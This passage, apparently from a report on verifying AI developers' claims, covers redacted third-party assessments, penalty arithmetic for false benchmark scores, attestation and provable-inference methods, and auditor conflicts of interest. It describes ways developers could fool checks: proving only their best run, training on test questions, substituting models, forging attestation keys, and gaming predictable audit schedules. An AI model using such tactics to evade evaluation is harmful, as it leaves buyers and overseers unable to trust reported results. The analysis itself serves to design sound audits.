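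Redactions can remove most of the evidence readers need to judge a conclusion. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. METR could also publish an unwelcome judgement in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

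Developers have good reasons to limit what assessors see and publish. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors. Assessors can also be targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for access to public models, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

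These reasons apply much less to benchmark scores. To repeat a test, an outsider needs access to the model, the questions and the settings, but not the training methods or the computing budget. Hazard tests are the main exception, because detailed results on weapons knowledge could be dangerous.

### Do the penalties outweigh the gain?

Lying is unprofitable when the chance of being caught and penalised is at least G / (G + F), where G is the value of admission and F is the penalty. Nobody has published a reliable figure for G, so the table shows the chance required at several values of G for a developer with an annual turnover of $10 billion, under the maximum fines in California, in New York for a repeat violation, and in the EU.

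| Value of admission | Fine of $1 million (California) | Fine of $3 million (New York) | Fine of $300 million (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | 25% | 0.3% |
| $10 million | 91% | 77% | 3% |
| $100 million | 99% | 97% | 25% |
| $1 billion | 99.9% | 99.7% | 77% |

The American state fines are too small to deter a large developer unless it is almost certain to be caught. The European fine grows with turnover, so it could deter a lie worth 1% of turnover if the Commission caught and fined one in four such lies. These figures assume the maximum fine, but authorities can impose less. California could fine a developer separately for each false statement, which would raise the total.

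The chance of detection varies even more than the fines. A 500-question re-test exposes a two-point exaggeration only about 31% of the time, as calculated earlier. At most 1.8% of the model-benchmark pairs that Reuel and colleagues collected had results from more than one party. At that rate of re-testing, the chance of detection is about 0.6%, so the penalty has to be about 180 times the value of admission to deter the exaggeration.

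A 500-question re-test, however, would almost always expose a ten-point exaggeration. If the chance of detection is 95%, a reputational loss worth one nineteenth of the value of admission is enough to deter the lie. This fits the earlier evidence that developers rarely invent scores for famous models on popular benchmarks, but this reasoning does not apply to benchmarks that nobody else runs.

So capability scores and safety statements need different fixes. Re-tests of a leading model's capability scores are common, so the selector mainly needs to add a penalty, such as a contract term that makes the developer repay its earnings if a score proves false. For statements about hazards, California and the EU already have penalties, but California's are small, and too few outsiders can test the claims.

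### Can a developer prove that a model produced a score?

A developer could also make its own test run verifiable, so that the selector needn't repeat it. For example, it could run the test on trusted hardware, a processor with a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The processor computes fingerprints of the model, the questions and the marking program, runs the test, and signs the score and fingerprints with a secret key tied to the chip. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public records. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a working prototype.

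Running a benchmark on confidential-computing hardware adds little time. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model queries. But the protection can fail against someone with physical access to the machine. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the keys with which Intel machines sign attestation reports. A developer that runs the test on its own machines could do the same and forge a score, so a neutral party should own the hardware.

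A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a research prototype for such proofs. The developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of model weights without revealing them. For each reply, the developer then computes a proof that the committed model produced it. A selector who has the benchmark's questions and correct answers can check the proofs and score the replies independently.

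These proofs take much more computation than running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of about 72 to 94 times per graphics processor, measured on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. The commitment is made once per model and takes about 39 minutes. One processor then proves about 110 tokens (word fragments) per second, and each proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check.

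This is practical for a short test. If each of the 198 questions on GPQA Diamond used all 1,024 tokens, one processor could prove the whole run in about half an hour. The proofs would fill 3.7 gigabytes, and the selector could check them in under an hour. However, FlashProve cannot handle more than 1,024 tokens per request (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). Models that reason at length and agents that work through a software task need far more.

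Either method can expose an invented number or a substituted model. If the provider also supplies proofs for customers' requests, customers can confirm that they are getting the model that was tested, which would have caught the Llama 4 substitution on Arena. But if a test's scores vary between runs, a developer can run it ten times and prove only the best run, unless the selector fixes the random choices in advance. A developer can also train a model on the test questions and then truthfully prove that this model answered them. Neither method shows that the test settings resemble the customer's use, or that the benchmark measures anything the customer needs.

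### Who keeps the checker honest?

A developer that cannot falsify a score may still be able to influence the person who checks it. Pollution audits in Gujarat, a state in western India, had this problem. The state required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

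Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the state regulator and 473 plants over two years. A random 233 plants moved to a new system, and the other 240 kept the old one. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
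- A separate team re-measured pollution at a random sample of plants to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on airborne particles, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system made such false readings about 80% less likely. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully only under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. Under the new system, plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

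Duflo and colleagues introduced all the reforms at once, so their experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Its 29% figure also isn't an estimate of how often AI assessors mislead anyone. METR and Apollo publish under their own names and depend on their reputations, which mattered less for an auditor whose report went only to a regulator. But AI assessment has the same conflict of interest, since developers still choose most of their assessors.

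| Gujarat's reform | Nearest arrangement for AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | Developers choose their assessors, and OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff |
| Central payment | Anthropic pays Accenture, while Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI |
| Random back-checks | None announced for embedded assessments, though anyone can repeat a public benchmark |

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better than its arrangement with Accenture. Dave and colleagues note that an evaluator that sells other services to a developer can have the same conflict of interest as one the developer pays for the evaluation itself.

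Working unpaid solves only part of the problem, because assessors still need the developer to grant them access again. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, a set of independence conditions from a group of evaluators, does nothing about the hope of future access, and that its employment check misses pending job offers. The relationships can become close. OpenAI, for example, considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a news report that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned the offer down.

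Gyges (2026) goes further, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's unwelcome finding about the warning threshold is evidence that it doesn't simply approve what it sees. But Gyges is right about its authority, since METR cannot make Anthropic change anything.

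Back-checks also have to be unpredictable. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a figure in each of twelve rounds and an auditor that checks a few of them. If the company knows which rounds will be checked, it can report honestly in those and exaggerate by five points in the rest, and the auditor never sees a discrepancy. A random schedule works only if the auditor keeps it secret. If the auditor secretly checks four of the twelve rounds at random, a company that exaggerates in eight rounds would escape detection only if all four checks fell on its honest rounds, a chance of 1 in 495.

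The company in the simulation can also avoid detection by reporting a score from a smaller sample. When the score is near 50%, the auditor has to tolerate a gap of about 3 points if the sample has 1,000 cases, but nearly 10 points if it has 100. With 100 cases, a five-point exaggeration passes even if the auditor checks every round, so the auditor should set a minimum sample size.

Gujarat's reforms would be hard to copy for embedded assessments. Few organisations have the expertise, developers need to trust whoever sees their secrets, and two competent, honest teams could judge a model's alignment differently. The reforms would be much easier to copy for benchmark scores, because several organisations can already run the same test on a released model. A group of buyers could pay these organisations from a common fund, assign each model to one of them at random and have a second tester repeat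 a secret sample. Kapoor and colleagues' agent runs cost less than $2 each, a small sum compared with the value of most contracts that such scores help to win.
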